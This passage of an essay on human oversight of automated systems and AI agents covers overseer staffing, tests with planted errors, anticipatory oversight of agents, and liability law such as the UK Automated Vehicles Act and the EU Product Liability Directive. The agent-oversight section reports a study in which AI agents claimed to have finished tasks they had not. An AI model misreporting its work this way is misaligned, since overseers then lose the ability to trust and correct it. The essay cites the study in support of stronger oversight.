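An overseer needs a workload that is neither too heavy nor too monotonous. The evidence about monotony is strong and goes back to Mackworth's experiments in the 1940s. Gaube and colleagues warn against targets that reward overseers for accepting outputs quickly. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) draws on research into ordinary jobs to argue that people oversee better when they find the role meaningful and can master it. That is plausible, but job satisfaction doesn't help an overseer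 who has only ten seconds to decide.

Overseers need protection from reprisal because someone who expects punishment for refusing has a reason to approve. Fear of punishment may also partly excuse an overseer who does approve. There is less direct evidence for this need than for the others. Sterz and colleagues suggest that people may let errors through if they have to write a report whenever they override the machine. The mock-jury studies also suggest a reason to approve, since jurors were hard on radiologists who had wrongly disagreed with an AI. An employer could reduce the pressure to approve by asking for reasons in a random sample of cases, including approvals.

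Finally, someone must keep a record of what the overseer saw. Without it, an inquiry can't tell whether she had the other six things. The NTSB could reconstruct the last seconds before the Tempe crash because it had the car's data and a video of the driver. *Meaningful Human Control over AI for Health* quotes a recommendation from the IEEE, a professional body for engineers, that automated weapons should have audit trails. A good record would show whether an overseer was careful. It would protect a careful overseer less well if her employer could edit it, so an outside body should hold a copy.

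| Requirement | Condition it mainly serves | Sign that it is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Authority to refuse | Causal power | Her refusals never change the final result |
| Independent information | Epistemic access | Everything on her screen comes from the machine |
| Enough time | Epistemic access | She decides faster than anyone could read the file |
| Competence | Epistemic access | She does no better than chance on test cases without the machine |
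| Bearable workload | Self-control | She catches fewer errors as her shift goes on |
| Protection from reprisal | Fitting intentions | Only refusals need a written explanation |
| A record of what she saw | Evidence for all four | The log contains only her name, the time and her decision |

### Staffing for 2,000 cases a day

An inspector can check the time requirement with arithmetic. Suppose an agency's software makes 2,000 decisions a day, and a person needs six minutes to review each one properly. Reviewing them all would take 200 hours. If a reviewer can do six hours of careful work in a day, the agency needs about 33 reviewers on duty. It must employ about 39 if each is absent one working day in seven for illness, leave or training.

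Suppose it hires five. They have 30 hours between them, so each case gets 54 seconds.

| Reviewers on duty | Time per case if they review all 2,000 | Cases they could review for six minutes each |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 54 seconds | 300 |
| 10 | 1 minute 48 seconds | 600 |
| 20 | 3 minutes 36 seconds | 1,200 |
| 34 | 6 minutes 7 seconds | 2,000 |

Each of the five reviewers has 400 cases a day. If she spends six minutes on each of the 40 that worry her most, she has two hours left for the other 360, or 20 seconds each. An inquiry into one of those 360 would find that she approved it in 20 seconds and might conclude that she was careless. But she didn't have time to spend six minutes on every case, and her employer could have worked that out before hiring her.

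With five reviewers, the agency could instead select 300 cases for proper review and admit that nobody reviews the other 1,700. People would then know which decisions the software had made alone. The agency would have to answer for how it chose the 300.

The six minutes are an assumption, and an employer that wants fewer reviewers has a reason to assume less. It can measure how long a review needs by giving experienced staff a set of cases, some containing known errors, and as much time as they want. It can then shorten the time in stages until they start to miss errors.

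### Tests with planted errors

Employers can also plant errors during normal work, as airports do with fake images of weapons. The overseer should know that these tests happen, but not which cases are tests. Someone must remove each planted case before it affects a real person.

A test with few planted errors gives only a rough estimate of one reviewer's ability. Suppose one of the five reviewers handles 8,000 cases in a month and her employer plants 50 errors among them, few enough to keep errors rare, as they may be in real work. If she catches 30, her catch rate is 60 per cent, but the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 46 to 72 per cent. Her employer can't conclude that she is worse than a colleague who caught 35. If all five reviewers have similar ability and together catch 150 out of 250, the interval narrows to about 54 to 66 per cent. An employer can therefore use the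 test more reliably to judge the job than to rank the reviewers.

Comparing reviewers' error rates can help to decide who is at fault for a mistake. If every reviewer misses a certain kind of error, the employer should change the screen, the training or the time limit. If four out of five reviewers nearly always catch it and the fifth seldom does, it is fair to ask her why.

Independent experts should also check a sample of each overseer's refusals to see how many correct outputs she overturned. A regulator should choose at least some of the planted errors, because the employer may choose easy ones.

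Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation*, compare this kind of testing with checklists. An auditor using a checklist might confirm that the system has a stop button and that the overseer has been trained and told about automation bias. This is easy to do, but the ten-second battery could pass. The alternative is to watch overseers work for a set period and measure whether they detect bad outputs and correctly override them. Planting errors is a practical way to do this, because the tester then knows which outputs are bad.

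Langer and colleagues acknowledge that testing is expensive and needs people who know how to run experiments. Results from one workplace may not apply to another, and nobody has settled how often to repeat a test after the software or the staff change. Some errors are also hard to define. A tester can plant a wrong date of birth, but to plant an "unfair" loan refusal, they must first choose among conflicting definitions of fairness. Yet if regulators set no testable standard, companies can defend almost any arrangement after an accident as the best available.

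They suggest combining the two methods, for instance by testing overseers when a checklist doesn't give a clear answer. But a checklist can give a clear answer that is wrong, so a regulator should require tests for decisions that could kill someone or take away a family's income, even if every box is ticked.

### How much the person's answer can change

Chiodo and colleagues classify oversight arrangements by how far a person can influence what the machine computes. They borrow from computability theory the idea of an oracle machine, an algorithm that can pause to query an outside source and continue once it has an answer. Here the outside source is a person. A query counts as "real" only if different answers could lead to different sets of results, and being able to stop the machine doesn't count.

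This gives three main types, which Chiodo and colleagues illustrate with a route planner:

| Type | Real queries | Route planner |
|---|---|---|
| Trivial monitoring | None | It proposes one route, which the driver accepts or rejects |
| Endpoint action | One, at the end | It offers several routes and the driver picks one |
| Involved interaction | More than one, perhaps without limit | Driver and planner work out the times, stops and roads together |

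Mathematically equivalent options aren't always equally manageable for people. In principle, a planner could replace 20 yes-or-no questions with one list of every combination of answers, but that list would have more than a million entries.

Chiodo and colleagues recommend aiming for more than trivial monitoring where possible. They argue that an overseer who can only say yes or no is especially prone to automation bias and fatigue, and may lack the courage to stop the machine. More interaction gives the overseer more influence, though it can also be tiring. They also warn that many small interactions may add up to very little influence.

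Their classification is a useful check on causal power, but it doesn't measure the other conditions. If the officer in the full-authority battery can only fire or hold fire, his job is classed as trivial monitoring, like the lieutenant's, even though he has minutes to decide, a second radar and a radio, while she has only a red symbol. The power to stop a weapon is also the most important power an overseer can have over it.

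They also claim that frequent interaction involves an unavoidable trade-off. It makes it easier to explain how a decision came about, because each query shows what the machine was doing at that point, but harder to say whose contribution caused a failure. This is partly true, but it is a problem mainly if we need to divide responsibility into shares, which moral blame doesn't require. An inquiry needs to establish what each contributor could see and do at the time.

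### Several overseers with different views

No single person can notice every kind of failure, so Gaube and colleagues distinguish at least three layers of oversight. In the real-time layer, a radiologist might correct an AI's report on one patient. In the systemic layer, a developer might watch thousands of reports for signs that the software is getting worse. In the compliance layer, a hospital official might check that everyone is following the law and order changes if they aren't.

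If hiring software rejects slightly too many women, a reviewer who sees ten applications a day may have no way to notice, because each rejection looks reasonable. Someone with the monthly totals could notice at once, so the reviewer is at fault for missing the pattern only if her employer gave her those totals.

Gaube and colleagues also break epistemic access into three questions: whether the right information is available, whether the overseer can detect it, and whether she interprets it correctly. At Three Mile Island, the water level in the reactor was not available to operators because no instrument measured it. An operator who misses a warning among a hundred flashing lights has the information available but fails to detect it. Blame is easier to justify when an overseer misinterprets information that was plain and covered by her training.

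They turned this account into a form for documenting who oversees what, and tried it on hiring, air traffic control, insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring case, it revealed that two official overseers might each leave a problem to the other. This is evidence that the form can expose gaps in a plan, but nobody compared organisations that used it with others that didn't, so we don't know whether filling it in prevents harm.

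Markus Langer and Kevin Baum helped write this work as well as the paper on the four conditions and the paper on compliance testing, so the agreement between the three is not independent confirmation.

### Overseeing an AI agent before it acts

AI agents make the time requirement much harder to meet. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a research group head whose agent answers her letters and arranges her meetings, handling dozens of items an hour. She might as well do the work herself if she has to approve each item, but if she looks only at monthly totals, she may notice a problem too late.

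Individual actions may also look fine even when they add up to a bad pattern. The agent declines some meetings each day, each for a sensible reason such as a full diary. But students tend to ask at short notice, so over a week they lose most of their supervision. The researcher cares about her students and would never have chosen this, yet she might have approved every refusal if the agent had asked.

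Baum and colleagues propose that she do most of her overseeing before the agent starts and after it has finished. Beforehand she writes what they call a normative agenda, which has four kinds of content:

- what the agent is to achieve, and which goals come first when they conflict
- what it may and may not do
- the values it should weigh when no rule settles the matter, such as her commitment to her students
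- the situations in which it must stop and ask her.

Afterwards she reads what the agent did, looks for patterns such as the refused students, and revises the agenda. This connects with tracking, since the agent may respond perfectly to immediate reasons, such as a clash in the diary, while ignoring her longer-term plans and values. She has to write those down because, unlike a human assistant, the agent won't pick them up from years in the profession.

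The agenda has no effect unless something makes the agent follow it. Training may make the agent more responsive to the overseer's instructions, but Baum and colleagues also want barriers that work whatever the agent is inclined to do, such as blocking its access to certain tools. The overseer also can't rely on the agent's account of its work. They cite a study by Shapira and colleagues in which agents reported that they had finished tasks when the computer's records showed they hadn't.

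Suppose she does all this well and the agent still leaks a confidential manuscript in a way nobody could have foreseen. Baum and colleagues hold that she remains answerable, because she had the opportunity to take precautions against leaks in general. She owes the manuscript's author an explanation, but she isn't to blame if her precautions were reasonable. If the agent ignored a sound agenda because of a design fault, the provider owes an explanation as well. The overseer's duty to answer comes with her role, unlike in Kiener's earlier proposal, which relied on somebody volunteering to answer for a machine.

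This is a sensible way to keep some control without approving every step, but it is a philosophical proposal that nobody has shown to work. Baum and colleagues acknowledge that it demands a lot of the person's time, and that agendas and inspection reports could end up being done only for show. They also restrict their account to one person supervising agents in her own area of responsibility. An employee whose company gives her an agent may have no say over what it can access and no hours set aside to inspect it. She needs the same authority, time and records as any other overseer, because without them the agenda would make her answerable for the agent without giving her real control over it.

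### The three batteries again

The lieutenant in the ten-second battery meets three of the four conditions. She has causal power, since the battery won't fire unless she presses the button. She controls her own movements, and she wants to protect the base without killing civilians. But she lacks epistemic access, which is enough to excuse her. More training wouldn't help, because her screen shows nothing for a better-trained officer to interpret. A bigger stop button or a rule that two officers must agree wouldn't help either. A feed from a second radar might, but only if she had time to read it.

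The officer in the full-authority battery has the authority, information, time and protection he needs, but we would still have to ask about his workload and competence before blaming him. If the air ambulance appeared in the fourteenth hour of his shift, or nobody had taught him to read the flight plans, he may have an excuse. A log of what was on his screen would help an inquiry distinguish an honest mistake from a failure to look.

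Nobody oversees the unattended battery while it is running, but the commander can practise anticipatory oversight by deciding where, when and at which kinds of aircraft it may fire, and whether it should hold fire when its confidence is low. The requirements apply to him at dusk, when he switches it on. If he could have left it off, had been shown the error rate and had time to compare its field of fire with the civilian flight paths, he is a much better candidate for blame than the lieutenant, even though he was asleep when it fired.

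### When more choice means more errors

Giving an overseer more power isn't always an improvement, because she may overrule a machine that is right. Sterz and colleagues describe research on a method called conformal prediction. The software produces a set of possible answers that contains the right one with at least a chosen probability. If the set has only one answer, the software uses it. Otherwise, a person chooses from the set. In some tasks, people and software were more accurate together when the person had to choose from the set than when she could choose any answer.

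Suppose an agency uses this method for its 2,000 daily cases, with a 95 per cent probability that the set contains the right answer. In up to about 100 of those cases, the right answer won't be in the set. A reviewer who can't go outside the set can't correct those cases and can't fairly be blamed for them. In the other 1,900 or so, the restriction may save her from mistakes. The agency might well be right to accept this trade-off, but it made the choice and is responsible for the cases she couldn't correct.

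A compromise is to let the overseer reject the whole set of options and send the case to someone with more time. This restores some of her power, though she will sometimes reject a set that contained the right answer. Professionals may also dislike having their options narrowed. *Many roads lead to Rome*, an interview study of physicians' attitudes to decision software, includes in its full title the complaint that AI "only shows me one road".

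Faas and colleagues found that drone overseers felt less responsible when the AI left them only one action to take. They suggest that the right balance depends on the overseer's job. She needs knowledge and a meaningful choice if she is there to prevent ethically bad outcomes, but these may matter less if she is there only to improve performance. An organisation can reasonably give her either job, but if it restricts her choices for the sake of accuracy alone, it shouldn't then blame her as though she had been free to decide.

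### When to assign no overseer

For some systems, nobody could do the overseer's job. An airbag has to inflate within a few hundredths of a second of a crash, so no one suggests that the driver should approve it. The manufacturer tests it, regulators set standards, and the driver doesn't take the blame if it fails. This is better than giving the driver a cancel button she couldn't press in time.

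An organisation should therefore ask whether an overseer could meet the seven requirements, and whether that would reduce the harm. If so, it should pay for enough time and staff. If not, it should consider whether the machine is safe enough to work alone. An airbag is safe enough, but a battery that might shoot down an air ambulance isn't, at least under a civilian flight path, and adding the lieutenant doesn't make it safe. Baum and colleagues similarly conclude that if current technology can't meet their oversight requirements for high-risk agents, organisations should wait to deploy them rather than lower the requirements.

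If nobody can effectively oversee a high-risk system covered by Article 14 of the AI Act, its provider can't comply by adding an overseer for show, and may have to redesign the system or keep it off the market. Where the law doesn't require an overseer, assigning no one can be more honest than assigning someone who can't do the job. The organisation would then have to say openly that the machine decides alone and name the senior person who approved this. People harmed by a decision could still appeal to someone with the time and power to change it.

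Companies may call oversight impossible when it is only expensive. The agency with 2,000 cases could review them properly if it hired 34 people or automated fewer decisions. It chose to give reviewers only 54 seconds, so it shouldn't be allowed to remove them on the ground that this is too short.

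## Placing liability on the organisations that control the system

An agency that gives its reviewers 54 seconds a case saves money on salaries, while the people whose cases they get wrong suffer the harm. There is a strong argument for making the agency pay for that harm, because it chose the software, the staffing and the time limit. The legal scholar Guido Calabresi made a general version of this argument in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), holding roughly that the cost of an accident should fall on whoever could have avoided it most cheaply.

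Suppose a company's delivery vans injure four people a year, each injury costs £60,000, and a better sensor would prevent all four for £100,000 a year. If the company has to pay for every injury, it will buy the sensor to avoid a bill of £240,000. If only one victim in four can prove that someone was careless, the company expects to pay £60,000, so letting the injuries continue is cheaper than buying the sensor.

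Control is usually divided between companies. With automated vans, for example, the manufacturer controls the design and testing, and the operator controls where the vans go and how many people watch them. But victims shouldn't have to work out who controlled what before they are paid. The companies have the records and can argue about their shares of the liability afterwards.

### Five rules and one broken leg

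Suppose a company runs twelve driverless vans, and one employee watches them all on screens from an office. One of the vans hits a cyclist and breaks his leg.

Under negligence law, the cyclist must prove that someone owed him a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care and so caused his injury. If everyone took reasonable care, he gets no compensation. The employee's carelessness is the easiest to prove, because the office camera shows her looking at another screen. Her employer will normally pay, but the court will have found her at fault. The cyclist could argue instead that nobody can watch twelve vans, which would be fairer to her, but he would need the company's records to prove it.

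Under strict liability, the company pays for the harm its vans cause even if it was careful. English law already treats keepers of dangerous wild animals this way. The cyclist has to prove only that the van injured him, so his claim no longer depends on what the employee was looking at. Product liability also makes the manufacturer pay without proof of carelessness, but the cyclist must prove that the van was defective.

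New Zealand has had a no-fault scheme since 1974. A public fund pays people for accidental injuries, and in return they mostly can't sue for compensation. Under a similar scheme, a cyclist injured in a crash involving an automated system would be paid quickly, but the company controlling the system might never have to explain the crash.

A law can also name an organisation that must answer to a regulator for how the vans behave. The regulator then investigates, so the cyclist has nothing to prove, but he gets no money unless the law adds a right to compensation.

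| Rule | Who pays | What the victim must prove | Does it close the accountability vacuum? | Does it protect the overseer? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence | Whoever was careless, or their employer | Carelessness, harm and a causal link | Only if he can get the evidence | No, her lapse may be his best evidence |
| Strict liability | The organisation running the system | Harm and a causal link | Mostly, if the organisation can pay | Partly, since his claim doesn't depend on her conduct |
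| Product liability | The manufacturer | A defect, harm and a causal link | Only for defects | Partly, since it directs attention to the design |
| No-fault compensation | A fund or insurer | An injury that the scheme covers | It pays him but may explain nothing | From most lawsuits, but not from prosecution |
| A named organisation | The organisation, if the regulator penalises it | Nothing | Yes, if the regulator uses its powers | Only if the law also gives her immunity |

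None of these rules is enough on its own to compensate the victim, make someone explain the crash and protect the overseer. Britain has tried to combine several of them.

### The British design for self-driving cars

Under Britain's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, a car counts as self-driving only if nobody has to monitor it or the road in order to intervene immediately. A company therefore can't make up for poor software by assigning someone to watch the car.

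Each authorised car must have an "authorised self-driving entity", such as its manufacturer, which is generally responsible for keeping it safe and legal. The entity must have a good reputation and sound finances, and is listed on a public register. If the car does something that would be an offence if a human driver did it, such as running a red light, the transport secretary can order the entity to fix the cause, compensate road users who suffered a loss, or pay a penalty. The transport secretary doesn't have to prove that anyone was careless, and can also suspend the car's authorisation. For journeys with no one in charge inside the vehicle, a licensed operator must detect and deal with problems.

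Crash victims have a separate route to compensation through insurers under an earlier law, passed in 2018, according to Shoosmiths' *Automated Vehicles Act spotlight on liability*. The law makes the insurer pay when an insured car causes an accident while driving itself, and lets the insurer recover the money from whoever was responsible.

The 2024 Act makes it a crime for a company to give the government false safety information or withhold information it must provide, but not for its car to kill someone. The maximum sentence is five years in prison, or 14 if the missing information would have revealed a heightened risk of the kind of incident that then killed or seriously injured someone. A senior manager who agreed to the deception is also guilty. These offences would cover the official in the unattended battery who hid bad test results, if he had done so while selling cars.

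The person in the driving seat is the "user-in-charge". While the car drives itself, she can't be guilty of an offence that arises from how it drives. If the car needs her to take over, it must issue a "transition demand" and give her a set period to respond:

| Stage | Her position if the car breaks a traffic law |
|---|---|
| The car is driving itself | Immune |
| It has asked her to take over, and the period is still running | Immune |
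| She has taken control | Liable for her own driving, but not for the results of what the car did earlier if she drives carefully |
| The period has ended and she has not taken control | Liable as a driver, unless the car failed to deal safely with her lack of response |

For example, if the car has strayed into a bus lane when she takes over, she isn't guilty of being there as long as she leaves when a careful driver would.

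She keeps the duties that she can fulfil without watching the road. She must be sober and hold a licence, and she remains responsible for tolls and for where she leaves the car. She also commits an offence if she lets the car drive itself when its condition is obviously dangerous, for instance with a loose load on the roof. If someone dies as a result, the maximum sentence is life imprisonment. This division is sensible because she can check the roof before she sets off but can't check what the software will do at the next junction.

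### Where the British immunity is weak

The handover is the hardest part to make fair. Endsley and Kiris's experiment suggests that someone who has been reading for an hour will have lost track of the traffic. The Act requires the handover period to be long enough for the user to prepare and take control, but sets no minimum in seconds. The government has asked for views on a minimum, according to Slaughter and May's *Shaping the future of automated vehicles*. If the minimum is long enough only for alert people in a simulator, ordinary users will become legally responsible for cars before they understand what is happening around them.

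A user who claims the immunity must also prove that she was the user-in-charge at the time and that the handover period hadn't ended. She will need the car's data for this, and so will the insurers. Mondaq's *Consultation On The Wider Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes access to that data as one of the most significant issues still to settle.

The British Act gives immunity to the user-in-charge, who must be inside the vehicle and doesn't have to watch the road, so many overseers get none. Rafaela Vasquez in Tempe and George McGee in Key Largo wouldn't have qualified, because both had to watch the road. The employee with twelve screens wouldn't qualify either, because he or she isn't in the vehicle.

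It does make it harder to mislead those people. According to Simmons & Simmons' *Key Updates to the UK's Self-Driving Regime* (2026), from 7 January 2027 companies may not use words such as "self-driving" or "driverless" to advertise a car to the British public unless the government has listed or authorised it as able to drive itself.

The Act could even create a new moral crumple zone. Regulations may require a company to nominate one employee as responsible for its safety information. If the information is false, that employee is guilty too unless she proves that she took all reasonable precautions. The company can avoid conviction by proving that it took such precautions itself, but a court must ignore that defence when it considers her case. In principle, a court could acquit the company and convict her. She has to consent to the nomination, but an employee who wants to keep her job may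 find it hard to refuse.

### How much of the Act is in force

The most important parts of the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, the rules on self-driving entities and the user's immunity, are not yet in force, according to the official online text current to 11 June 2026. Provisions on tampering with a vehicle's software and fitting unsuitable software took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Sections 55 and 56 of Automated Vehicles Act entered into force*. Most of the part on permits for automated taxis and buses followed on 15 May.

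The government can't authorise any car under the Act until Parliament approves a statement of safety principles. Lightwood, the transport minister, said he would put the statement before Parliament in 2027 (*New consultation on draft statutory statement of safety principles for automated vehicles*, 2026). The draft requires cars to be as safe as "careful and competent" human drivers, but leaves the safety of handovers to other rules. In October, techUK expected the consultation on the remaining framework around the turn of the year (*Automated Vehicle Safety standards proposed by the government*). CMS expects full implementation in the second half of 2027 (*UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*). Until then, no driver can rely on the immunity, and there is no evidence of how it works in court.

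### Defective software in the EU

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive of 2024 covers products that companies put on the market or into service after 9 December 2026. It replaces a 1985 directive under which lawyers disputed whether software was a product. The new directive counts software as a product, whether it is inside a machine, on a computer or in the cloud, except for free and open-source software supplied outside commercial activity.

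A manufacturer could previously argue that the product was sound when it left the factory. Under the new rules, it is also liable for defects that arise later from things within its control, such as a bad update or a missing security update. Courts must consider a product's ability to keep learning, and the preamble states that a manufacturer who designs a product that can develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm. This rejects Matthias's conclusion that nobody should answer for such behaviour, at least for compensation.

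The cyclist would still have to prove a defect, harm and a causal link, but the directive makes this easier. If he has a plausible case, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence, and must presume that the product was defective if the manufacturer refuses. If the technology makes proof excessively difficult, he only has to show that a defect, or its link to his injury, is likely. A manufacturer can still avoid liability by proving that no one could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, though countries may remove this defence.

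The overseer's mistakes don't reduce what the manufacturer owes the cyclist. If a faulty update made the van ignore cyclists and the overseer also failed to stop it, the manufacturer remains liable for the whole loss. It may try to recover some of the money from her employer, but it can't pay the cyclist only a third because she was two-thirds to blame. His compensation can be reduced only if he was careless himself.

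The directive covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to private property or data. It doesn't cover a lost job, a refused loan or an unlawful debt. Victims of a scheme like Robodebt in Europe would have to use other laws, which may require them to prove that an official was at fault.

### Paying for civilian deaths in war

Rebecca Crootof proposed "war torts" in 2016. A tort is a wrong for which the victim can claim compensation in a civil court. She argued that states should be liable when their autonomous weapons seriously violate humanitarian law, even if nobody had the intent that a war crime requires. In a 2022 article, she extended the idea to civilian harm from any weapon, including harm from lawful attacks.

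The broader version gives states better incentives. If a state had to pay only for deaths caused by autonomous weapons, it could save money by using human crews, even if they killed more civilians. If it had to pay in both cases, it would pay less compensation by using whichever killed fewer civilians.

The families in Zaporizhzhia would have to prove that a Russian weapon killed their relatives, and the wreckage helps to show that. They wouldn't need to identify the operators or prove what the operators knew. But they would still need a tribunal with power over Russia and some way to collect the money. Since 2024 Ukrainians have been able to submit claims to a Register of Damage set up through the Council of Europe, but the register records claims and cannot pay them. A treaty on war torts would have the same difficulty with any state that refused to join.

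Crootof means war torts to supplement prosecutions, and states currently pay nothing for most lawful attacks. Both points weaken the objection that a rich state might treat compensation as the price of killing civilians. A better objection is that payment wouldn't protect the lieutenant in the ten-second battery, because the ministry could compensate the families and still court-martial her. The ministry would at least have a financial reason to find out why her screen had no list of civilian flights.

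### Approval before an agency uses an algorithm

Compensation comes after the harm, and when a public body pays, the money comes from taxpayers. Green would hold agencies accountable earlier, through a two-stage alternative to relying on individual overseers that he calls "institutional oversight".

The agency must first justify in writing why an algorithm is suitable for the decision. If it plans to rely on human oversight, it must also show evidence that people can provide that oversight, ideally from tests with the same algorithm. It must then submit the justification for democratic review and can't use the algorithm without public approval.

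If Australia had required this before Robodebt, the department would have had to defend income averaging and its legality in public, where any casual worker could have pointed out the flaw. It would also have needed evidence that recipients could find their old payslips.

This would protect overseers from impossible jobs, because an agency would have to publish how many errors they missed in the time it gave them. But it wouldn't compensate anyone, and approval might be a formality if those giving it lack time or expertise, which is the same problem Green finds in human oversight. Voters may also approve an unjust system if it harms only an unpopular minority. Courts would therefore still need to oversee agencies, and an appeals process would need to be able to change the algorithm as well as the individual decision. It would be sensible to reserve the full procedure for decisions that can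 seriously harm people, and to repeat it when the software changes substantially.

### Blame, deterrence and contracts

Compensation doesn't satisfy people who want someone to blame, so Danaher would expect a family to keep looking for a culprit after the insurer has paid. The family is right to want a prosecution if someone concealed a danger, and strict liability doesn't prevent one, but if nobody did anything wrong, the law shouldn't blame someone just to comfort them. Strict liability does help the overseer, because the family can get money for its bills without proving she was careless. The main risk is that the company will pay quickly and say nothing, as Uber did when it settled with Elaine Herzberg's family on secret terms. To prevent this, the company must have a duty to explain what happened that is separate from its duty to pay.

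Strict liability may also deter companies from offering useful systems, but this is less of a worry when the system replaces something more dangerous. *Automated vehicles* (2026), the British government's consultation paper, cites research in which Waymo's self-driving cars in the United States had 92 per cent fewer injury insurance claims than human drivers over 25.3 million miles. If an ordinary car costs £500 a year in injury claims, a car with that record would cost £40, and strict liability would give it an advantage. Waymo supplied the data. Other companies' cars may be worse, but strict liability ought to deter those.

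The objection is stronger when a company pays for the harm but other people get most of the benefit. In the 1980s, lawsuits led several American manufacturers to stop making childhood vaccines. Congress responded by creating a no-fault compensation fund, financed by a tax on each dose. A similar fund might suit medical software that saves many lives but occasionally causes a death, provided that hospitals still had to report and explain the deaths.

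Companies can also move costs by contract. A software supplier may make a hospital promise to cover any claims, although the hospital can't inspect the code. The EU directive doesn't let a manufacturer limit by contract what it owes an injured person. Companies can still divide the cost among themselves, which does little harm if each pays for what it controls. A company could put its vans in a subsidiary with no other assets, so strict liability needs compulsory insurance or a financial test like Britain's.

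The cost can even fall on the employee. In *Lister v Romford Ice* (1957), a lorry driver carelessly injured his own father at work. His employer's insurers compensated the father, then sued the driver in the employer's name to recover the money, and Britain's highest court ruled in their favour. Insurers later agreed among themselves not to bring such claims except in cases of collusion or wilful misconduct. A law meant to protect overseers should include that restriction rather than rely on insurers' restraint.

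### Inquiries that don't assign blame

If overseers know that the organisation will pay, they may take less care. Complete immunity would make this a serious problem, because someone watching vans from an office doesn't risk being injured in a crash either. But the law can exempt overseers from punishment for ordinary lapses and still punish them for switching off their screens. Britain's user-in-charge, for example, still has a duty to stay sober.

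Aviation has gone furthest in separating learning from punishment. Under international rules, the sole purpose of an official air accident investigation is to prevent future accidents, not to apportion blame. In the United States, pilots can also report their own mistakes in confidence to a system run by NASA. A pilot who reports an accidental breach of the rules within ten days can usually avoid a penalty, but the protection doesn't cover crimes, accidents or deliberate breaches.

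In 2001, Denmark protected air traffic controllers who reported their own errors. According to *A Roadmap to a Just Culture* (2004), a report by an international aviation safety group, reports rose from 15 to 980 in a year. The increase shows that fear of punishment had kept controllers quiet, but not that they stayed as careful as before or that the protection made flying safer.

The Automated Vehicles Act provides for inspectors on the same model. Their purpose is to find out what caused an incident, and establishing blame or liability is "no part" of it. They can interview a witness before the police do. Their reports can't give an opinion on who was at fault, but may include findings that readers could infer it from. The Act leaves the question of whether courts can use the reports to later regulations.

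If prosecutors could use what an overseer told an inspector, her lawyer would advise her to say nothing. If courts also couldn't see the machine's records, victims might be unable to prove their case. The best compromise is probably to protect what people tell inspectors but let courts obtain the machine's records.

Such a system would have treated Vasquez's streaming of a television programme as a deliberate breach and left her open to punishment. But it would have let a driver whose attention drifted on her seventy-third trip along the same route report the lapse without being punished. At Uber, which dismissed half of the drivers it caught using their phones, that driver would have had good reason to keep quiet.
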